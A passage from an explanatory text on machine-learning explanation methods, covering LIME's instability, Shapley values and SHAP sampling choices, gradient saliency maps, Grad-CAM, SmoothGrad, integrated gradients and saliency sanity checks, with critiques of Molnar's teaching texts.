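That defence does not apply when the same input and model get different explanations because the random samples differ. In *LIME and Sampling*, a companion to Kopper's chapter, Gruber repeatedly ran LIME on models of house prices and bike rentals. The coefficients were steadier with more samples and less steady for models with jagged prediction surfaces. Binning did consistently worse than drawing from a smooth estimate of each feature's distribution. Gruber recommends running LIME several times and averaging the results,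 which also gives a confidence interval.

LIME's explanations still vary between reruns, but how much they vary depends on the task. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to energy systems. Ten reruns gave very consistent explanations for fault detection, but explanations of a neural network that predicted energy use varied more for cases near the boundaries between building types.

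Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples by proximity. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) showed in *GLIME* that tiny weights can instead make LIME's explanations unstable. They ran LIME twice on the same photograph, with 16,384 samples each time but different random seeds, and the two explanations overlapped by only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

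The analysis uses LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25. With 20 superpixels, a typical sample has ten switched off, which gives it a weight of exp(−10/0.25²), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with one switched off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The fit also includes a small penalty on large coefficients, and when the weights are this small, the penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Their small remaining values depend on which of the rare nearby samples the run drew.

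### What the repairs achieve

GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, so it draws nearby samples more often instead of drawing distant ones and then ignoring them. One version, GLIME-Binomial, is meant to produce the same explanation as LIME, and its two runs overlapped perfectly. However, by Tan and colleagues' formula, a width of 0.25 switches off any given superpixel only about once in nine million draws. With 20 superpixels, all 16,384 samples would usually be copies of the original image, so the explanation would be the same every time but would not show which superpixels mattered.

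Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input and does not depend on a baseline. Its overlap was 0.95. The user still has to choose the neighbourhood by setting the sampling distribution and its spread.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab et al., 2025) catalogues nearly 50 variants of LIME. DLIME, for example, replaces random samples with clusters of training data, and OptiLIME picks the kernel width automatically to balance stability against fidelity. Knab and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating the variants. About half had no available code, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. It is therefore hard to tell which variant works best.

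None of them settles how large the neighbourhood should be, and an automatic rule still has to trade one goal against another. Kopper suggests using the smallest width that gives stable coefficients, which worked well on the simulated data. For many days in the bike rental data, however, the explanations were unstable until the kernel was so wide that they had become global. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists the width among the settings that are hard to tune. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents a non-linear variant that imitates black boxes more closely than LIME does at the default width, but a closer fit within a neighbourhood is not evidence that the neighbourhood is the right size.

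A stable explanation can also be wrong. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME can credit features that have no influence near the input, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. The lender's model from the discussion of global surrogates shows how this can happen. It scores applicants as 10x but gives 0 to the 1% from one district, so x makes no difference for an applicant from there. If LIME samples the district at its frequency in the data, about 4,950 of 5,000 samples come from outside it. With a wide kernel and no bins, the linear fit gives x a slope of almost 10 and the district a coefficient of about −5. The fit captures the district rule that the global surrogate missed, but it wrongly implies that a higher x would help this applicant. A narrower kernel would reduce the false slope, but the fit would then depend mainly on the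 50 or so samples from the district.

For tabular data, an analyst should therefore report LIME's coefficients for several widths and random seeds instead of a single bar chart. If a sign flips as the width changes, a ceteris paribus plot of that feature will usually show why, as it would for the four points above. These checks address only honest mistakes, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that people can also manipulate explanations from both methods to hide a model's bias.

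## Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings or costs among its members. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the rule to a single prediction, with the input's features as the members. It needs no kernel width, and its scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. But the analyst still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and that choice can move credit from one feature to another.

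### Splitting a taxi fare

Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, explains the rule with three friends who share a taxi home. Alice and Bob live together, Bob insists on a luxury car, and Charlie lives further away. The fare depends on who is in the car:

| Nobody | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Alice, Bob | Alice, Charlie | Bob, Charlie | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
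| $0 | $15 | $25 | $38 | $25 | $41 | $51 | $51 |

In game theory, the passengers are players, any group of them is a coalition S, and the table gives the value function v. The amount Alice adds to the fare depends on who is already in the taxi: $15 if it is empty, $3 if only Charlie is in it, and nothing if Bob is. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging the amount each player adds over every order in which the players could join.

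The three friends can get in in six orders. Alice is first in two of them, joins Bob alone in one, joins Charlie alone in one, and is last in two. Her share is (2 × 15 + 0 + 3 + 2 × 0)/6 = $5.50. The same calculation gives Bob $15.50 and Charlie $30, and the shares add up to $51. For a set N of p players, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ_{S ⊆ N without j} [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of player orderings in which exactly the members of coalition S come before player j. The second is what j adds to S.

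Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the full coalition.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. Charlie's dog, who travels free, pays $0.
- **Additivity:** if the friends also split a bill for ice cream, each person's share of the total is the sum of that person's shares of the two bills.

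### Turning a prediction into a game

Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed explaining predictions with Shapley values in 2010, but few people took up the idea. Molnar suspects that slow computation and the lack of published code were among the reasons. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and Lundberg's open-source package, shap, made it easy to use.

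The features are the players, and the amount to divide is the prediction minus the average prediction. The value of a smaller coalition is harder to define. A taxi can leave with an empty seat, but a model of flat prices needs some number for the area. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that researchers have filled this gap in several ways, with very different results. If x_S holds the input's values for the features in S, and C is the set of absent features, three common choices are:

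| Method | Where the absent values come from | v(S), before subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed reference input b | f(x_S, b_C) |
| Marginal sampling | Any row of the data | E[f(x_S, X_C)] |
| Conditional sampling | Only rows that match the input on S | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that Lundberg and Lee then approximated it with marginal sampling by assuming that features are independent. The two agree if that assumption holds, which it rarely does.

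For a linear model, marginal sampling gives the score already worked out for flat 4: the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average.

### Three ways to estimate the values

With p features there are 2ᵖ coalitions, which is over a million for 20 features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. The *SHAP* chapter of *Interpretable Machine Learning* teaches three faster methods.

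KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression:

1. Sample coalitions, writing each as a string z of ones (feature present) and zeros (absent).
2. For each coalition, keep the input's values where z is 1, fill the rest from a random row of the data, and get the model's prediction.
3. Weight each coalition with the SHAP kernel.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression of the predictions on the ones and zeros. Its coefficients estimate the SHAP values.

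With M features, of which |z| are present, the kernel is

π(z) = (M − 1) / [(M choose |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)].

With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features gets a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five gets about 0.0014. Molnar explains that adding a feature to an empty coalition isolates its own effect, and adding it to all the others shows its effect including interactions, but half-full coalitions provide little information about any single feature. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the regression has to match both exactly.

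For the taxi, the kernel gives all six remaining coalitions the same weight, 1/3. The least-squares shares that add up to $51 are again $5.50, $15.50 and $30. LIME can use the same ones and zeros, but it gives more weight to coalitions with fewer features missing. With the SHAP kernel, LIME would also estimate Shapley values.

The permutation method adds the features one at a time in a random order, then adds them again in the reverse order. In the order Alice, Bob, Charlie, they add $15, $10 and $26. In reverse, Charlie adds $38, Bob $13 and Alice nothing. The averages are $7.50 for Alice, $11.50 for Bob and $32 for Charlie. These add up to $51, but each still differs from the exact value, and averaging over more orders brings them closer. The method uses each prediction in two steps, which saves time. The shap package uses ten permutations by default, and KernelSHAP is no longer its default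 method.

TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and collections of them, such as random forests. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 predictions, so evaluating most coalitions repeats earlier work. TreeSHAP avoids this repetition by following the tree's branches. Molnar reports that the computing time grows with TLD² instead of TL2ᴹ, for M features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. For 20 features and 100 trees of depth 5, these are 80,000 and about 3.4 billion.

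TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version uses marginal sampling and is now the SHAP package's default. The older, path-dependent version is closer to conditional sampling. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different explanations of two trees that compute the same function. Suppose x₂ is almost always equal to x₁, both are 0 or 1 equally often, and the input is (1, 1). If a tree splits only on x₁ and returns its value, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. If a second tree also returns x₁ but splits on x₂ first, then on x₁ in both branches, each feature gets about 0.25. Molnar warns that path-dependent TreeSHAP can give a non-zero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction, as it does to x₂ in the second tree. A feature that no tree splits on always gets 0.

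Sundararajan and Najmi find a similar problem in Deep SHAP, a variant for neural networks that applies the Shapley rule layer by layer. For x₁ · x₂ · x₃, where every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives them 1/4 each and x₃ 1/2. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2.

### From single predictions to plots

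Running SHAP on every row gives a table of scores with one column per feature, and analysts draw several plots from it:

- SHAP feature importance is the mean absolute score in a column.
- The summary plot has a line of dots for each feature, one dot per row of the data. A dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.
- The dependence plot shows one feature's values on the horizontal axis and its SHAP values on the vertical axis.

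SHAP dependence plots can reveal interactions that partial dependence hides. For the earlier model x₁ · x₂, with x₂ equally often +1 and −1, the partial dependence of x₁ was flat. The SHAP value of x₁ is ½x₂(x₁ − ½), so the dots form one rising line and one falling line. Their slopes are ±½, half those of the prediction, because SHAP splits the credit for the interaction equally between x₁ and x₂.

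SHAP importance does not depend on whether the predictions are right. For model A on the four flats, the SHAP values of area are −150, −50, 50 and 150, which gives an importance of 100. If someone replaced the true prices with random numbers, the SHAP importance would still be 100. Permutation importance would change, because it measures the loss of accuracy.

### When one feature copies another

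The choice between marginal and conditional sampling matters most when features are strongly dependent. Janzing and colleagues use an extreme case in which the model returns x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the two features' Shapley values sum to 0.5.

| Features present | Average prediction, marginal | Average prediction, conditional |
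|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two sampling methods differ only in the row for x₂ alone. Marginal sampling sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary, so the average stays at 0.5. Conditional sampling uses only rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in those rows.

With marginal sampling, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so the SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. With conditional sampling, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, so half the credit goes to a feature the model never uses.

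Aas and colleagues defend conditional sampling. They argue that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S, which under squared error is the conditional expectation. They warn that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model, and they extend KernelSHAP to account for dependence.

Janzing and colleagues reply that this "improvement" is a mistake. Explaining a model means finding out what its inputs cause it to output, which requires setting some inputs by hand and leaving the others alone. Setting x₂ by hand does not change x₁, even if the two always match in the data. In the notation of causal inference, the relevant quantity is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], which for a model's inputs equals the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee should therefore have defined SHAP values with the marginal expectation,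 which they used only to approximate the conditional one.

Sundararajan and Najmi also criticise conditional sampling. They note that Shapley's axioms still hold for the value function v but no longer translate into sensible properties of the model f. One of their examples is the model 100x + y, with three equally likely rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 increases the prediction by 1, but the conditional score of y falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x is always 1 when y is 0, and x adds far more to the prediction than y does. The marginal score of y rises from −0.67 to 0.33.

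Their objection that conditional values break additivity is weaker. Their example splits a model into y² and x and treats each part as a single-player game. If both features are players in both games, the conditional values add up.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If none of the input's values occurs in any other row, conditioning on any one feature leaves only the input itself, and all features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used three of the ten features in a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features, and when the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten scores were identical. Averaging over similar rows helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

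The usual remedy is to model the dependence between features. VVSOR's *shapr* (2025), a presentation of the software that grew out of the work by Aas and colleagues, cites methods that use variational autoencoders, vine copulas and conditional inference trees. Each of these is itself a model and can be wrong, so a strange explanation may reflect an error in that model rather than something in f.

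### Which sampling method is right?

Critics object to marginal sampling because it uses inputs that cannot occur. If the model in the copy example returned 10 for the impossible input (0, 1) and x₁ for every other input, its predictions on real inputs would not change, and the conditional values would remain 0.25 for both features. But the marginal average for x₂ alone would rise to (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, and the marginal SHAP values would become −2 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂. Slack and colleagues' attack on SHAP exploits this weakness by making the model behave differently on artificial inputs.

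Even so, Janzing and colleagues' approach better shows what the model computes. For flat 4, conditional sampling gives area and rooms 75 each under both model A and model B, so it does not show which feature each model uses. Marginal sampling shows this by giving 150 to area under model A and 150 to rooms under model B. The strange values −2 and 2.5 also show that the model behaves oddly outside the data.

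Conditional Shapley values measure what a feature's value reveals about the prediction, which can be useful in an audit. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnic group. If an auditor adds ethnic group to the game as an extra player, marginal sampling always gives it a score of 0, but conditional sampling can give it a non-zero score if it is related to postcode. A non-zero conditional score therefore doesn't prove that the model uses ethnic group directly.

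Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, traces the contradictory advice in the literature to the methods' implicit assumptions and uses causal arguments to resolve it. Bucur (2025) sets out three ways to divide the credit when a model uses only one of two related features. All the credit can go to the feature the model uses, the two features can split the credit they share, or the shared credit can go to the root cause. In the copy example, if x₂ causes x₁ in the world, the root-cause answer is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The data alone cannot justify that answer, because they would look the same if x₁ caused x₂.

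Choosing a baseline avoids sampling. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms stated directly in terms of the model. Their proof does not determine which baseline to use. In the copy example, the baseline (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 1, and the baseline (1, 1) gives it a score of 0. Averaging the two scores gives 0.5, which is the marginal answer.

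*Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* (2025) found little agreement between variants of the Shapley calculation, even for highly accurate predictions. Its recommendation to check explanations with alternative methods is sensible, but marginal and conditional values can disagree without either being wrong.

### Broader objections

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, argue that Shapley values have mathematical problems as measures of importance and that fixing these problems adds complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning. The copy example supports their argument, because conditional sampling cuts the score of x₁ from 0.25 to 0.05 when the data contain nine copies of x₁ instead of one, although the model has not changed. Marginal sampling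 avoids this but creates impossible inputs.

They also argue that Shapley values do not suit what people want from an explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi's work partly answers this objection. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that none of the rejection is attributed to age and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. The scores still do not show how much the applicant would have to change to get the loan.

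Huang and Marques-Silva go further in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), showing that a feature's Shapley value can be non-zero even when the feature is logically irrelevant to the prediction. They count a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

One of their proofs uses a function that returns 1 when exactly one feature differs from the input. A similar small example has three independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns 1 if x₃ = 1 and exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and otherwise returns 0. For the input (1, 1, 1) it returns 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees that result, and any set of fixed features that guarantees it must include both, so x₃ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still 1/6, while x₁ and x₂ get −5/24 each.

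The conflict can be starker if the output can be any number. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1, but returns 2 for the input (0, 1) and −2 for (0, 0). For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the prediction. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0, and x₂ gets the entire 0.5 difference between the prediction and the average output.

The arithmetic is correct, and the features are independent in both examples, so marginal and conditional sampling give the same result. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), published three years before the refutation, contains a possible reply. It treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid kinds of explanation. Shapley values give a feature's average importance over a neighbourhood of inputs, while minimal sufficient sets identify the features needed to determine the model's output for this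 input alone. In the three-feature example, x₃ = 1 raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5 when nothing else is known, and the positive score of x₃ reflects that increase.

This reply justifies the mathematics but not the way many people use SHAP. Someone who asks which features settled a decision wants the sufficient set, and SHAP can point to the wrong feature. The problem is SHAP's choice of value function, because the Shapley formula works with others. If v(S) is 1 when fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, then x₁ and x₂ each get ½ in the three-feature example, and x₃ gets 0. A more general impossibility theorem also limits what SHAP and similar methods can reveal about a model.

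### What a SHAP value does not mean

A SHAP value describes a feature's contribution to a model's prediction, not the feature's effect in the world. When Janzing and colleagues call the inputs causes, they mean causes of the model's output, and they leave open how the features affect one another in reality. For the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues studied, SHAP values could correctly show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma protects people.

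A feature's SHAP value also differs from the change in the prediction after removing the feature and retraining the model, as in LOFO. In the copy example, that change would be 0 for x₁, but its marginal SHAP value is 0.5. Some early work applied the Shapley formula to models retrained on every subset of features. In the copy example, this would give each feature 0.25, the same as conditional sampling, because a good learner that sees only x₂ can still predict perfectly.

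A SHAP value also does not measure how the prediction would change if the feature's value changed. Under model A, a flat of 62.5 m² has the average area, so area gets a SHAP value of 0, even though each extra square metre would add 4,000 euros to the predicted price.

The score also depends on the background data, the rows that supply the absent values. The area of flat 4 gets 150 when compared with all four flats, but would get 0 if compared only with other flats of 100 m². Molnar's April 2025 newsletter post, subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA", is about this dependence.

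LIME and SHAP scores can differ without either being wrong. Aas and colleagues describe SHAP as explaining the gap between a prediction and the average for everyone, and LIME as explaining the gap between the prediction and the average for similar cases. They also mention that Lundberg and Lee found Shapley values agreed with people's explanations much better than LIME did. This agreement is evidence that Shapley explanations are plausible, but it is little evidence that they are faithful to the model.

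### How Molnar teaches SHAP

In the preface to *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, Molnar recalls that he at first left SHAP out of *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He then ran a Twitter survey on the most used methods, in which most people chose "Other" and many complained that SHAP was missing. He describes his attitude as "a mix of admiration and frustration" and agrees with some of the criticism that SHAP is computationally demanding, hard to interpret and overhyped, but the book's web page calls it "the Swiss army knife of machine learning interpretability".

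Molnar's *SHAP* chapter openly discusses the main dispute, which is over how to sample features. He writes that marginal sampling puts too much weight on unlikely data, while conditional sampling changes the cooperative game that defines the Shapley values and can give an unused feature a non-zero score. He cites Aas and colleagues as well as their critics. He also warns that people can use SHAP to hide a model's bias and that Shapley values can be misinterpreted, and he admits that he has not fully understood the TreeSHAP algorithm. The chapter would be more useful if it also explained which kind of sampling suits which question.

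The SHAP book covers the problem at greater length, in a chapter on correlation that includes a section called "A philosophical problem". It offers three solutions: reducing correlation in the model, explaining correlated features together, and conditional sampling. It is fair to call conditional sampling a solution only if readers understand that it changes the question being answered. Another chapter covers ten limitations, including the lack of consensus on what an attribution should look like, and a section elsewhere distinguishes SHAP values from "what-if" analysis.

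Both books get some details wrong. The *SHAP* chapter introduces its penguin example as a model that predicts sex, but then interprets several of the plots as if the model predicted species. The SHAP book says LIME satisfies the efficiency axiom, whereas Aas and colleagues say LIME does not guarantee this.

The *SHAP* chapter repeats a more technical error from Lundberg and Lee, the claim that symmetry follows from consistency. Consistency is the most important of the three properties they used to replace Shapley's axioms. It requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample using the model x₁ · x₂ · x₃, an input of all ones, and data in which each feature is rarely 1. Always adding the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ satisfies all three properties but gives nearly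 all the credit to x₃, so symmetry has to be a separate requirement.

The most misleading passage for a student is probably the SHAP book's explanation of what a feature adds to a coalition. Molnar defines the value function with marginal sampling but then interprets the feature's contribution as the change "from knowing" one more feature, which is the conditional interpretation. In the copy example, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the best guess of the prediction from 0.5 to 1, but the book's formula gives x₂ a contribution of zero.

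## Gradient saliency maps and integrated gradients

SHAP needs many predictions to explain one, which is slow when the features are the pixels of a photograph. For a neural network, gradients are faster to compute. The gradient of an output is the rate at which it changes with each input, and the software that trains the network can compute it for every pixel in a single backward pass. Plotting these values over the photograph gives a saliency map.

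An alternative to using gradients is to slide a grey square across the image and record how far the score for a class falls at each position. Bau (2024) calls this occlusion method useful and intuitive in *Salience Maps*, a chapter of course notes, but the method takes hundreds of runs of the network per image.

### The plain gradient

If S(x) is the network's score for the class of interest, the plain gradient map is

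E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Each number can be used to predict the effect of a small change. If a pixel has a gradient of 2, raising its value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. For model A, which computes a flat's price as 4 × area, the gradient is 4 for every flat. This is the price of an extra square metre, which a SHAP value does not give.

Most image networks contain ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), passing on positive numbers and replacing negative ones with 0. On the backward pass, a unit whose input was negative blocks the gradient, because a small change to that input would not affect the unit's output. Two popular variants alter this rule. DeconvNet blocks negative gradients instead, and Guided Backpropagation blocks the gradient if either the gradient or the unit's input is negative.

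| Input to the unit | Gradient from the layer above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient is the derivative of the score. The variants often give cleaner pictures, but their values don't predict how the score changes when a pixel changes.

### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

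Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer consists of feature maps, which are small grids recording where in the image each learned pattern appears. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is its number of cells, Grad-CAM computes a weight for each map and then adds the maps up:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤᵥ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵤᵥ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each, (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 2), with weights 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is (1.5, −1.5, 0, −2), and the ReLU removes the evidence against the class by setting the negative values to zero, which leaves (1.5, 0, 0, 0). Only the first quarter of the image is highlighted. The software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the result blurry. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation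 map.

SmoothGrad tackles a different problem. Training rewards a network for correct answers, not for smooth slopes, so its gradients can fluctuate over tiny distances. SmoothGrad averages the maps of N noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ), with gᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* suggests setting the noise level σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and using 50 noisy copies of the image. For a single ReLU with input z, the plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while the SmoothGrad value rises gradually and equals 0.5 at z = 0.

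Molnar tries all three methods on photographs in *Saliency Maps*. One shows a dog beside a copy of his book, and the network labels the photograph "greyhound". The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM highlights only the book area, which Molnar says "makes no sense at all". But the network gave "greyhound" a probability of only 35%, and it is unclear from the picture whether the map is wrong or the network responded to the book.

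### Saturation

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Consider the model

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. Its output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), yet both gradients at (1, 1) are 0, because lowering either input slightly leaves the sum above 1. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with σ = 0.2 only about one noisy copy in 5,000 has a sum below 1, so each input gets a score of about 0.0002.

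Confident classifiers are prone to the same problem. The softmax function that turns scores into probabilities has almost no gradient when activations are large, as Sankaran explains in another set of course notes, *Saliency Maps* (2026).

Molnar describes this example in words but leaves out the outer "1 −". He gives a ReLU unit two inputs with weights of −1 and a bias of 1, and says its activation equals the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. But ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) falls from 1 to 0 as the sum rises, then stays at 0. When both inputs are 0.2, it returns 0.6, not 0.4. His conclusion that the gradient vanishes when the sum exceeds 1 is still right, but the error will confuse a student who checks the arithmetic.

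Molnar cites *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) for the saturation problem. The paper introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input, so a feature can get credit even where the gradient is zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also use a reference input, or baseline, but keep true gradients. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

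IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the saturation example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the sum of the inputs is 2α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches ½, and 0 from there on. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the line, and each input changes by 1, so each input gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

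Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness. To prove it, let h(α) be the model's output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and completeness provides a check on the approximation. With ten points in the example, the gradients are 1 at the first four and 0 at the rest, so each input gets 0.4. The total of 0.8 shows that the steps are too coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

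Completeness does not determine how to split the credit. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ would give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, which also add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it gives equal credit to inputs that have equal values and interchangeable roles, and claim that it is the only path that always does so. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and characterises the method by four other sets of axioms. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a path that is not straight.

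Baseline Shapley averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be changed from their baseline values. It gives the same scores as integrated gradients in the saturation example, but the two methods differ for the model min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Baseline Shapley gives each input ½, because changing either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

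### Choosing the baseline

For a linear model with coefficients wᵢ, integrated gradients reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). If the baseline is the average flat of 62.5 m², integrated gradients assigns 150 to the area of flat 4 under model A, the same as its SHAP value. Sankaran's formula omits the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), so it would give 4, the plain gradient. One exercise is to determine whether the two methods give the same map for a linear model. They do under the formula in the notes, but generally not under the original one.

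Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's score is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of 0, even if the network relies on it. If a network recognises crows by their black feathers, a black baseline gives purely black pixels no credit. A grey baseline has the same problem with grey pixels.

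The method has nevertheless helped researchers find errors. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts molecular activity, several atoms got identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

Molnar mentions that integrated gradients is complete and warns that the choice of reference image has a big effect. He gives formulas for the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, but no formula or derivation for integrated gradients. This is a serious gap, since integrated gradients is the only one of the four with a guarantee about what its scores add up to.

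### Scrambling the weights and the labels

A saliency map can look convincing because the photograph has clear outlines, regardless of what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests to check for this problem.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps reveal nothing about the relationship between images and labels.

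| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive |

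Guided Grad-CAM's maps also hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. But by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated gradients falls in between because it multiplies the gradients by the input. Suppose five pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). If the gradients are (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.6, 0.2), multiplying gives (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6, 0). Replacing the gradients with the random numbers (−0.4, 0.7, −0.9, 0.5, 0.1) gives (0, 0, −0.9, 0.5, 0). Both signs flip, but a heat map of absolute values would look almost the same. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation, because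 integrated gradients was sensitive to random weights when the experimenters left out the multiplication.

### How the teaching texts report the result

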